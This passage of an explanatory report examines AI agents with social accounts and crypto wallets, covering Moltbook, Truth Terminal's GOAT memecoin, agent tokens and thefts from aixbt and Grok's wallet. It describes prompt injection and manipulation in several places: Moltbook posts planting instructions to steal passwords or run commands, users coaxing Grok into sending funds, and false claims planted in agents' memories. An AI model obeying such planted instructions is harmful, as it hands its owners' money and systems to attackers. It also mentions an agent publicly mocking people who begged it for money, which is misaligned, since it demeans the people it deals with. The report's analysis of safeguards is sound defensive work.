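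Much of the agents' behaviour followed Moltbook's instructions closely. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that agents ignored the site's general advice to upvote good posts until voting became a step in the checklist. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of posts per day halved. The company's staff could change what thousands of agents did without speaking to their owners. A test based on each agent's timing would miss this influence.

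The agents also tended to repeat themselves when left running. Lai and colleagues measured how much each account's posts differed within a week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Reddit users averaged 0.79 and Moltbook agents 0.49, and the agents' figure fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. Agents with more varied posts tended to have owners who valued originality and gave them broad material to work with. The study can't show that the owners caused the variety, because the agents also ran on different models and had different tasks.

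### Two networks with less human interference

Chirper.ai, a site similar to X, is a useful comparison because people write an agent's starting description and then leave it alone. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of the site's agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Humans were the seventh most popular topic, and hashtags included #AIRights, #SaveHumanity and #KillAllHumans. The agents' posts became less like their starting descriptions over time, while agents that followed each other became more alike.

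So hostile talk about humans can appear without anyone prompting that specific post. Language models are trained on a lot of fiction about robot revolts, and "AI" was also one of the most common subjects in the starting descriptions. This doesn't prove that Moltbook's manifestos arose the same way, but it weakens the argument that a human must have written or prompted them. It is also weak evidence that the agents wanted a revolt.

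On AI-Gram, people can like posts but can't write them. *AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026) describes 1,007 agents that look at images, generate their own and reply to one another with more images. After each cycle, an agent pauses for a random 10 to 45 minutes. If the pauses are spread evenly over that range, their coefficient of variation is about 0.37, which Li would call autonomous. But an agent may also comment, follow someone or do nothing. If it had a one-in-six chance of posting in each cycle, the coefficient for the gaps between its posts would rise above 0.9, in Li's unclear range, even with no person involved.

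AI-Gram's agents also held longer exchanges than Moltbook's. Shin found 498 chains of image replies, with an average depth of about four and a maximum of 60. The agents' instructions didn't tell them to start chains, though replying with an image was one of the six actions available to them. On Moltbook, only 0.5 per cent of threads with comments reached a depth of three. The lack of conversation there may therefore have been due more to the site's design than to a general inability of agents to keep a conversation going.

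### Staged theatre or an early warning

People could post on Moltbook as agents, some of the most famous screenshots were marketing or fakes, and spammers had obvious reasons to join. These are good reasons not to treat the viral posts as evidence that machines had spontaneously turned against humanity. But it doesn't follow that people wrote most of the ordinary posts, and Li's timing test is too unreliable to establish that.

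Moltbook can also be read as an early warning about what happens when thousands of agents read text from strangers. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers considered the security problem more serious than the number of human owners. *When Agents Talk* argues that a malicious post is dangerous whether an agent or a person wrote it, because many agents are built to trust what they read. It classified 18.28 per cent of 228,684 posts as harmful. Most of these were manipulative in tone, a category that may be too broad, according to the study. But 3,378 posts, about 1.5 per cent of the total, were explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and instructions to run commands on the owner's computer.

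The two readings are compatible, since a person posing as an agent can exploit real agents. The early-warning reading seems more useful, but its weakness is that 10a Labs counted malicious posts and not the agents that obeyed them. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues on a private copy of Moltbook showed that agents can absorb false claims from a feed and act on them later, though getting an agent to hand over a password is probably harder.

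## Truth Terminal: how posts became a crypto fortune

Truth Terminal is an X account that posts the output of a language model. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built the model and runs the account. In October 2024 people began calling Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, because a stranger had named a memecoin after one of its posts and traders had sent Truth Terminal nearly two million of the tokens. Some people who worry about AI saw a scenario they had long feared, in which an AI system charms people into giving it resources. Sceptics saw crypto traders playing with an art project. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing who did what and in what order, which several published accounts get wrong.

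### The model and its odd training

In early 2024, Ayrey spent his evenings in long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. To free up his evenings, he wrote a script that let two copies of Claude talk to each other. Pirate Wires, which interviewed Ayrey in 2025, reports that one copy had a prompt full of ideas about self-awareness and the other had a prompt to simulate a computer. From 19 March, Ayrey published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the two copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early internet. Ayrey and Claude then wrote a mock-academic paper about the religion, which Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates to 20 April.

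Claude wrote the religion, but Ayrey wrote the prompts and picked out that conversation. *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, a chronology on the forum LessWrong, states that Ayrey had also fine-tuned Claude (trained it further on chosen text). A reader corrected this in a comment, saying that Ayrey had only given Claude long, weird prompts.

Ayrey fine-tuned the model behind Truth Terminal, a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. (Many reports say it was Llama 3.1, but Meta released that version in late July 2024, after Truth Terminal had started posting.) The training text included the paper and about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a copy of himself, but that a coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The resulting model was crude, funny and attention-seeking,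 and it kept bringing up goatse.

The account began posting on 17 June 2024. The model typed commands into a simulated computer terminal, and the software published whatever followed the words "twitter post". For the first 18 days the account posted jokes and musings that didn't mention goatse. On 5 July it posted that it would get its information from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and on 8 July it named goatse in reply to a user who had written "deep shitposts". *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events* compares the change to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. The comparison seems far-fetched, because the model had been trained on a paper about goatse and would probably have brought it up eventually.

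### Andreessen's $50,000

On 8 July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal". The Information reports that the account had only a few dozen followers before Andreessen found it, and Pirate Wires reports that it had 8,000 within about a week. Andreessen therefore gave the account much of its first audience as well as its first money.

In its posts, the model specified what it wanted the money for. Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* lists a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for the model's creator. Andreessen agreed and sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, just over $50,000, to an address the account had posted. Whoever controlled the wallet then moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

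That was presumably Ayrey. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that he confirmed at the time that he had created the bitcoin wallet. Andreessen later called the money an unconditional research grant to both the bot and Ayrey. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was paying a person and that both men played up the story of an AI seeking its freedom. This seems right, since the model had no way to spend bitcoin.

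The bot had also included a cryptocurrency in the plans it posted to Andreessen before he offered the grant, although *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode by Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), presents the grant as what sparked the bot's ambition to launch one. The bot suggested that only people who had interacted with it enough should be allowed to buy. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that users quickly began "farming" interactions with the account in the hope of qualifying. Some of the account's early engagement therefore came from people who hoped to make money from it.

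### A stranger creates GOAT

The official token never arrived. At 10:11 pm on 10 October 2024, according to *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, the model posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the model, which said it would keep "writing about it until I manifest it into existence". Just over an hour after the post, a crypto enthusiast tagged the account in a post about a new token named after the species, GOAT for short. At 1:16 am, Ayrey asked the model on X whether it endorsed GOAT and would buy any. Twelve minutes later, it replied that it endorsed the token.

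Ayrey has denied any part in the launch. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* identifies the creator only as EZX7c1, a username on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a memecoin. The Information reported that the bot hyped the token "unprompted" by Ayrey, but its first endorsement was a reply to a question he had asked. He doesn't appear to have told the model what to answer. Still, anyone who knew the model had been trained on a goatse religion could have guessed that it would endorse a token named after goatse.

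Early buyers had a lot to gain from an endorsement. Pump.fun prices new tokens along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with every purchase. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) explains that the price rises faster as more people buy, so late buyers get fewer tokens for the same money. GOAT started with a market capitalisation of about $5,000, according to The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches*, so anyone who bought then could profit as the account attracted more buyers.

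Traders also wanted to give the bot a stake. On 12 October the account posted a wallet address on Solana, the blockchain that GOAT uses. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that another X user had prompted it to create the wallet. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes traders as "coaxing" the address out of it. The model could only generate text, so a person must have set up the wallet. DL News reports that Ayrey appears to have done so. Traders soon sent the wallet about 1.93 million GOAT, along with other memecoins whose backers hoped for a mention.

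A post by AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to the dangers of AI, helped the GOAT token double in value by the end of 15 October, and may have raised the price more that day than anything the AI wrote. The account wrote that Andreessen had sent bitcoin to an AI "to help it escape into the wild" and that the AI had now "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. People misread the post and told each other that an AI had created its own currency.

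On 24 October GOAT nearly reached 88 cents before settling at 70 cents, for a market capitalisation of $711 million, according to Unchained. The Defiant suggested that Andreessen's podcast might have caused part of that rise. The price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November (CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*), which valued the whole supply at about $1.36 billion.

### Who controlled the account

The five questions from the start of the report have fairly clear answers here, except for the one about approval.

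Ayrey set the model's goals, though partly by accident. The model described its purpose as making fart jokes, writing poetry and thinking about the "goatse singularity". Those interests came from training data that Ayrey had assembled and that the coding error had distorted. He then chose to give the model an account instead of correcting it.

Accounts conflict over who approved the posts, though nobody seems to dispute that the model wrote them. Blockworks reported that Ayrey approved them before publication, and guessed that he had nudged the bot towards Andreessen. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* reports that Ayrey insists the model wrote its posts without his intervention. He told others that he monitored the account in case it posted something racist, and that he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse image.

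Ayrey described a larger role in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. He said that he selected "branches" (alternative continuations) of the model's output, found the important parts and generated further text from there. He also told Pirate Wires that he didn't let Truth Terminal tweet some things. If most of the selection happened before publication, the two deletions show very little of his influence. On this evidence, Truth Terminal was closer to an approved-post account than to a heartbeat agent, although the amount of supervision may have changed.

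Ayrey held the login and the wallet keys. He said in October 2024 that he managed the wallet and would pass it to a trust or something similar. On 23 October the account posted that it had "no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet", and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help it get one.

Andreessen's grant could pay for the bot's computing, and Ayrey could shut the bot down whenever he liked. A wallet of its own would not have changed that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about AI agents in general.

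### What the wallet was worth

The wallet's GOAT came from gifts, not trading, and its value on paper changed greatly with the price. Arkham valued the 1.93 million tokens at $635,000, and soon afterward BeInCrypto valued them at a little over $832,000, or about $0.43 each. Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* gives a price of $0.0138 for 12 August 2026.

| Date | Price of one GOAT | 1.93 million GOAT on paper |
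|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $0.33 | $635,000 |
| Later in October 2024 | $0.43 | $830,000 |
| 24 October 2024 | $0.70 | $1.35 million |
| 17 November 2024 (peak) | $1.36 | $2.62 million |
| 12 August 2026 | $0.0138 | $27,000 |

The last row shows what the original gift would be worth, not the wallet's holding in 2026, because the wallet bought more GOAT in January 2025.

Selling all the tokens at once would have brought in less than these amounts. Much memecoin trading goes through pools, which hold a quantity of the token and a quantity of money and set the price automatically. In the most common design, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant. If a pool holds T tokens and D dollars, someone who sells s tokens receives, before fees:

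proceeds = D × s ÷ (T + s)

An imaginary pool holding 5 million GOAT and $3.5 million would price the token at $0.70. Selling 1.93 million tokens into it would yield $3.5 million × 1.93 ÷ 6.93, or about $975,000, instead of the $1.35 million they were worth at the starting price. The average sale price would be $0.51, and the next seller would start at $0.36. If all one billion tokens were sold into this pool, their owners would together get less than $3.5 million, although the market capitalisation had been $700 million.

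The wider market for GOAT was much deeper than that pool. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk* reported $407 million in trading volume on a day when the token traded near $0.84, about 250 times the value of the bot's 1.93 million tokens. Volume overstates how much money is available because the same tokens change hands repeatedly, but an anonymous holder who sold slowly could probably have got close to the market price.

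The bigger problem was that people knew which wallet was Truth Terminal's. The same CoinGape article reports that traders worried just because the bot's funds had moved to another wallet. If the bot, the token's mascot, had started selling, many holders would probably have tried to sell before it sold more.

Reports of the wallet's total value differ partly because they come from different days and partly because they count different things. Unchained gave the higher of the two figures from the week of Armstrong's offer, and CoinGape's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Makes a Proposal to AI Crypto Millionaire* gave the lower.

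| Date | Source | Reported value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Arkham | $656,000 | $635,000 in GOAT and a few other memecoins |
| 16 October 2024 | Ettinger | Just under $500,000 | The whole Solana wallet |
| Later in October 2024 | BeInCrypto | Over $1 million | The whole wallet, including $832,000 in GOAT |
| About 23 October 2024 | CoinGape | $3.5 million | $1.3 million in GOAT and $2.2 million in other tokens, from the tracker Solscan |
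| 24 October 2024 | Unchained | $9.4 million | $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens, from the tracker Sonar Watch |

The last two sources give nearly the same value for GOAT but differ by almost $6 million on the other holdings. Prices may have moved between the two readings, but a more likely reason is that the trackers treated obscure tokens differently. A tracker that values millions of units of a rarely traded coin at its last price will report a large value for them. None of these totals includes Andreessen's bitcoin, which went to a separate wallet.

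The wallet's largest holding later became Fartcoin, another memecoin that grew out of the account's posts. Its market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. That month Ayrey sold 15 million Fartcoin from the wallet in a private deal, to a buyer who agreed to hold them for the long term so that the sale wouldn't crash the price, CryptoRank reports. The wallet kept about 5.1 million more, worth about $7.4 million on paper at $1.45 each. (CryptoRank prints "5.1B", but its dollar value is only consistent with millions.) At the same price the 15 million would have been worth $21.75 million, though a buyer who promised not to sell would presumably have wanted a discount. According to CoinGape, the deal took place on 21 January and the proceeds went into more GOAT, so that part of the fortune was still exposed to a fall in a memecoin's price.

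### The hack, the foundation and the fall in price

In late 2024 a hacker took over Ayrey's own X account, not Truth Terminal's, and used it to promote a scam token. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who cheated the buyers and lost the money in online casinos. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of crypto crime, linked the hack to takeovers of accounts belonging to McDonald's, the singer Usher and others. The Defiant's *Fortnite Player Gambles Away $3.5M From Memecoin Rug Pulls* reports ZachXBT's estimate that all the takeovers, including Ayrey's, brought in more than $3.5 million in total. The claim that one suspect was responsible is an allegation.

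In a rug pull, the people behind a token attract buyers and then sell them their own large holdings. The McDonald's hacker controlled 75 per cent of the token's supply through about 100 wallets and could attract buyers without an AI, using only the login to an account that traders were watching. GOAT was more widely held in October 2024, when its ten largest holders had about 10 per cent of the supply and Ayrey and the bot together had 0.3 per cent.

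In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. This could make it harder for Ayrey to spend the money alone, but the AI still can't sign anything without the custodians. Ayrey has publicly treated the AI as a sovereign entity, and he hopes it will eventually choose to invest and sit on his board.

By then Ayrey had also added a filter to reduce the account's interactions about crypto. In 2025 the account had about 250,000 followers, and the model was talking to invited guests on a forum run by Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral. The BBC published a feature by Aidan Walker on Truth Terminal in October 2025.

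By August 2026 most traders had moved on from GOAT, and its market capitalisation was $13.77 million, about 99 per cent below its peak. CoinGecko recorded $1.29 million of trading in one day in 2026. Earlier, when the whole supply was worth $18.85 million on paper, CoinMarketCap put liquidity at 7.64 per cent of that, or $1.44 million. If that figure includes both sides of the trading pools, as is usual, only about half of it was money that sellers of GOAT could take out.

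### An AI that persuaded people, or an art project that traders used

The case that the model persuaded people starts with its posts requesting money, after which Andreessen sent some. Its posts also included a promise to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until it existed, which happened within hours. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* treats this as hyperstition, a story that comes true because people act on it. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness".

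Truth Terminal's posts could move prices. When Armstrong offered help with a wallet, the model ignored the offer and asked what species Russell was. Traders guessed that this meant Armstrong's dog and bought a token called RUSSELL, which rose 30 per cent within hours, according to *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*. The post was only a question, though the chronology describes it as an endorsement. Traders were searching the account's posts for anything that might be the name of a token, so the price rise shows that the account had influence, but not that it persuaded anyone.

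Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT before traders sent it the tokens, and CoinGape reports that it went on promoting GOAT. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) gives the AI too much credit by describing an agent that received a wallet containing GOAT and then promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. CryptoSlate's *Autonomous AI agent earns $500,000 in crypto after spurring memecoin movement* wrongly states that Truth Terminal did not promote these tokens.

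The best evidence for the sceptics is a memecoin named after Moo Deng, a baby pygmy hippo in a Thai zoo. It was worth $90 million in the week GOAT took off, and nobody thinks the hippo persuaded anyone to buy it. GOAT was worth about three times as much at the time, but the comparison suggests that becoming the mascot of a valuable token requires fame and a good story but no plan.

People made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour, and traders sent some to its wallet because a mention from the bot could raise a coin's price. Some people also manipulated the model. The bot once posted about a token after another account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave.

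The fortune is therefore better described as the result of an art project that traders used, though this understates the model's contribution. One sceptic whom Ettinger quotes concluded that the AI "was coached into saying dumb shit and then unrelated people memed it". There is no good evidence that Ayrey dictated the posts, and GOAT would not have had its name without the model's joke about a new species. But traders probably valued the belief that a machine had come up with all this by itself most of all. Blockworks similarly wrote at the time that buyers could justify choosing this memecoin over millions of others because AI agents had spent months creating it. A person secretly writing the same posts could have profited just as well from the belief that a machine was behind them.

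## Agent tokens and wallets since 2025: gains, thefts and mistakes

Thousands of other agent tokens followed GOAT. In October 2024, the month GOAT appeared, the platform Virtuals Protocol began letting people launch an AI agent together with its own token. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that people had launched over 17,000 agents there by September 2025. Some of these agents, and a few others that had not requested a token, ended up with wallets worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but several then lost much of the money.

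### How a token pays an agent

On Virtuals, the first buyers of an agent's token pay a price set by a bonding curve, the same kind of rising-price formula that GOAT started with. They have to pay in VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, so a popular agent also creates demand for VIRTUAL. When the agent token's market capitalisation reaches a threshold, trading moves to an ordinary liquidity pool.

The agent's posts help attract buyers, whose money can reach the people behind the token in two ways. Anyone who got tokens early can sell them at a higher price. Some platforms also take a fee from every trade and pass part of it to the token creator's or the agent's wallet. Fee income doesn't depend on the price going up, since people who sell in a panic pay the fee too.

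Suppose the fee is 1 per cent, the agent's wallet gets 40 per cent of it, and people trade $1 million worth of the token in a day (all invented figures):

$1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 = $4,000

The $1 million needn't be new money, because $50,000 that changes hands 20 times produces the same volume. The agent's income comes from the traders, and if they lose interest and volume drops to $10,000 a day, the agent earns $40.

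### Large valuations and small funds

The main alternative to Virtuals was ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents. It became popular through ai16z, an agent that was supposed to invest a shared fund. The ai16z token's total market value peaked at $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025, but Yu and colleagues found that the fund never held more than about $23 million. The token's peak value was 118 times the fund's. For Vader AI, an agent on Virtuals, the ratio was more than 5,000. Established crypto lending and exchange projects have ratios below one.

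*Eliza* (2025), the ElizaOS developers' own paper, gives an even larger figure. It measures the software's success by the combined market capitalisation of projects that used it, which was over $20 billion on 1 January 2025. That total includes the full value of every partner, however little its agent contributed, so it is almost useless as a measure of what agents earned.

Agents relied on people more than the marketing suggested. ElizaOS agents can't trade unless a developer installs an optional plugin, and the public ledger doesn't show whether the model or a person initiated a trade. Yu and colleagues closely examined ten prominent projects and found only three that actively traded with pooled funds. They couldn't confirm that any of the three traded without human help. The ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said that most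 agents on its platform were basic connections to outside services.

### aixbt and the stolen dashboard

The AI agent aixbt, which launched on Virtuals in late 2024, comments on crypto markets on X. Holders of its token get access to its market analysis. On 18 March 2025 the agent sent an attacker about 55 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth roughly $100,000.

The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) gives two explanations for the loss that are hard to reconcile. One is that somebody coaxed the agent into paying through a series of posts. The other comes from the account's pseudonymous maintainer, 0rxbt, who denied that anyone had manipulated the agent and said the attacker had broken into the team's dashboard. If 0rxbt is right, the attacker used the operator's own controls, so even a model that nobody could persuade would have lost the money.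 But 0rxbt had a reason to prefer this explanation, because people buy the token partly for the agent's judgement.

The price of aixbt's token fell by 21 per cent that day, to about $0.094. If roughly a billion tokens were in circulation, as in mid-2026, holders lost about $25 million on paper, 250 times the amount stolen. Other news may have caused some of the fall.

### Grok's unplanned wallet

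On 7 March 2025, X user domin asked Grok for a token name and ticker, and Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, the token was then created by Bankr, a bot that creates tokens and manages wallets in response to messages on X. Bankr automatically gives a wallet to every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account got one. A share of every DRB trade went to that wallet.

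*The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that DRB reached a market capitalisation of $38 million within three days. ForkLog cites an early estimate by the team behind Base, the blockchain that DRB uses, of over $200,000 in fees. Peaster reports that by 14 March the wallet had received more than $600,000 after the first day's events, and that trading reached $25 million in a single day. At the invented rates above, that much trading would bring in $100,000, so the fee figures are believable. However, the wallet received part of its fees in DRB, which was worth only what buyers would pay for it.

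A user wanted a token, Bankr's software created the token and the wallet, and traders supplied the money. Grok only answered a question about a name, but the Base team presented the episode as an AI owning wallets and making markets.

Later on 7 March, another user talked Grok into sending away about 4 ether of the fees, worth around $8,500. In response, Bankr's developers made their bot ignore Grok, which by then had helped create 17 tokens.

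In May 2026, when that protection was no longer in place, an attacker used prompt injection to get Grok to issue a transfer instruction, and Bankr sent the attacker three billion DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr's team had dropped the block on Grok's replies while rewriting the software, and added a stricter one after the theft.

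Bankr says that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, that Bankr doesn't hold the keys, and that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the funds. But Bankr's software signed and sent the transfer, so the money could move only if Grok posted an instruction and Bankr accepted Grok's posts as orders. Bankr's developers could stop accepting them at any time, as they did in 2025, and Grok then couldn't spend anything.

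About 80 per cent of the stolen funds were returned. A group of DRB supporters told BeInCrypto that the thief offered to return them only after the community found out his personal details. So the recovery seems to have depended on having an identifiable person to pressure (a later section covers how investigators trace crypto).

More money may soon be at stake. On 31 August 2026, the payments company MoonPay launched a wallet and payment tool inside Grok, available worldwide, according to *X’s AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026). A successful attack on such a tool could cost users their own savings rather than an unplanned windfall.

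### Lobstar Wilde and the forgotten balance

Lobstar Wilde is an OpenClaw agent that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, released on X in February 2026. This account comes mostly from *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash wrote under the name pashpashpash. Pash gave the agent a wallet with $50,000, an X account and access to trading tools, and told it to be itself and have fun.

Strangers then created a token in the agent's name without asking. They directed the trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave it 5 per cent of the supply. The agent made a routine of finding people begging for money in its replies, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of its own token, sending it to them and mocking them publicly. The posts attracted attention, which led to more trading and more fees.

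One morning the agent's software crashed because a tool's name exceeded a length limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent learned from them that it gave tokens to beggars, but not that it already owned about 50 million tokens, because it had never saved that fact to a file.

Soon a user asked for 4 SOL (about $320), supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its token and only then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, mistook them all for the ones it had just bought, and sent them to the user. Pash values the gift at about $450,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values it at $441,000. The recipient probably couldn't have sold the tokens for close to either amount, because these are paper values and the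 token's entire supply was worth only about $9 million on the same basis.

The mistake made the agent more famous. Its post about the loss had 600,000 views by the end of the day, and the token's market capitalisation recovered within an hour. Pash reports that the wallet then recovered to over $300,000 through fees. An extra $250,000 in fees would have required $62.5 million of trading at the rates in the earlier example, so either this token paid its creator's wallet at a much higher rate or some of the gain came from something else. The agent spent some of its money paying strangers $500 each to do odd tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone.

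The request may have been a lie, but it asked for only $320, and nobody needed to deceive the agent about its balance. A limit of $500 per transfer, enforced outside the model, would have prevented the loss. So would checking the balance before the purchase as well as after. Pash knew about this weakness in the agent's memory but still missed it.

### False memories and planted instructions

An agent can also remember something false. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw agents were misled by false claims, including some about finance. An agent that has saved such a claim may later repeat it to its owner without its source, and the owner may then trust it more than they would have trusted the original post. This was a laboratory result, and none of the thefts above depended on a false memory, but a loss caused by one would be hard to notice because it would look like an ordinary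 bad investment.

Li cites an early analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found planted instructions in 2.6 per cent of Moltbook content. *When Agents Talk* sorted the malicious posts it found on Moltbook into 74 types. It also found harmful material in communities where agents discussed trading and automation, so an agent looking for market news can't avoid such material just by staying away from suspicious forums.

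All these failures are more expensive in crypto because no bank can reverse a transfer. After the 2026 theft, Bankr added restrictions on which computers can use a wallet, narrower permissions for connected software, and a switch that stops replies on X from triggering any action. Each change makes an agent safer by reducing what it can do without a person.

### What the market was worth

Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* reports that the combined value of agent tokens peaked at about $20 billion on 6 January 2025 and fell to $11.3 billion within days. CoinGecko gives a lower peak of about $16 billion. By mid-2026, its *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap* showed $2.79 billion for the category.

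Even that overstates how much survived, because the category is broad. Its two largest members, Venice Token and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, made up almost a third of the total, and neither is the token of a social media personality. The Virtuals platform has kept far more of its value than the agents people launched on it. Its token, VIRTUAL, was worth $353 million, while aixbt's was worth $18.7 million and Vader AI's $1.4 million. The ElizaOS token, successor to ai16z, was worth $3.9 million, more than 99.8 per cent below the peak. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) found that Virtuals had about 90 per cent of the combined value of 13 agent projects with listed tokens, and that most tokens for particular applications were worth less than $1 million.

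The Moltbook memecoin is the hardest episode to assess. Li mentions its 1,800 per cent rise only in passing and gives no record of prices or trading volume. A rise of that size can require little money. In a pool like the one described in the last section, the price rises with the square of the dollars in the pool, so a 19-fold rise needs about 4.4 times as many dollars. If the pool began with $50,000, purchases of about $168,000 would produce that rise. The rise is a sign of excitement about Moltbook, but it isn't evidence that any agent, or anyone else, became rich.

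### Who made the money

Yu and colleagues estimated gains and losses for 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 agent projects. By the end of February 2026, these wallets had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. About 28 per cent were in profit, and the top 1 per cent of those, 2,590 wallets, had made $1.81 billion, or 81.4 per cent of all gains. The projects' own treasuries had gained $34.3 million, most of it unrealised.

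The totals below are the study's average result per wallet multiplied by the number of wallets, except those for Truth Terminal and Zerebro, which come directly from the study.

| Project | Wallets | In profit | Median result | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | 26.1% | −$3.93 | −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | 35.8% | −$0.01 | +$24.1 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | 23.7% | −$0.19 | +$8.4 million |
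| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | 6.2% | −$29.69 | −$165.8 million |
| Seven others | 81,642 | 4.3% to 27.5% | $0 to −$21.05 | −$53.9 million |

Aiccelerate DAO, a project with about 1 per cent of the wallets, accounts for 86 per cent of the net loss. One of its wallets lost $56.7 million. The study treats any increase in a wallet's balance as a purchase at that day's price, even if the tokens were a gift or an allocation to insiders. The wallet's owner could therefore have received the tokens for free before their paper value fell sharply. The method would also understate the profits of insiders who sold tokens they got for free.

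The $191.7 million figure is a shaky estimate of what the public lost. The finding that gains were concentrated is probably more reliable, and is about what one would expect when early buyers sell to later ones. The typical wallet lost a few dollars or less, but one person can own many wallets, and some people had large losses. Two of the authors work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works for Ava Labs, a blockchain company, so they had little reason to make the sector look bad.

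### Can an agent that gives its money away become powerful?

An agent with a public account and a wallet is unusually exposed to theft, because anyone can message it and see what it holds. Attackers, like operators who publish thousands of videos, can succeed through volume. If each message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading an agent to empty its wallet, then 10,000 independent messages have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. People also have more reason to keep trying when an agent holds more money.

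An agent can lose money and still grow richer. Grok's wallet lost about $8,500 on its first day and took in over $600,000 over the following week. Lobstar Wilde gained followers by giving away nearly everything. An operator can also keep most of the funds where the model that reads replies can't reach them. The aixbt theft affected only a wallet for building model portfolios, according to the agent's own post. How easily an agent can be persuaded therefore limits what it can safely hold in the wallet it uses in public more than what its operator can accumulate elsewhere.

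The best-known agents have kept little money. On 30 November 2025, Yu and colleagues counted 421,080 holders of aixbt's token, but the agent managed only $3,393. The ai16z fund held $138,957, down from a peak of about $23 million.

It isn't clear whether better models have made agents harder to rob. Grok gave money away in March 2025 and again in May 2026, after more than a year of progress in AI, but the second theft was possible only because Bankr's developers had also dropped a safeguard. Nobody has published how many attempts failed between the two thefts. A newer model might refuse 99 per cent of the messages that fooled its predecessor and still lose the wallet's funds to one of the rest. Lobstar Wilde's error came from missing information, though a more careful model might have checked whether $300 could have bought 52 million tokens.

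The evidence on whether agents can trade profitably is also out of date. Yu and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which most language-model agents did no better than buying and holding shares. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, and those tests can't show how well they would trade. Better trading would help an agent replace stolen funds, but it wouldn't stop a thief who had the operator's password.

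## Earning from customers, donors and advertising

Most of the money in agent tokens came from traders hoping the price would rise. Customers, donors and advertisers pay for other reasons, and their money doesn't disappear when a memecoin loses popularity. An AI-run account will probably need such supporters if it is to cover its own costs for years.

Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for a self-funding agent, over a period such as a day or a week, as

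expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

The cost of failed attempts is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent charges $25 for a report, spends $5 on each attempt and produces an acceptable report one time in ten. On average, it spends $50 for every report it sells, so it loses $25 per sale.

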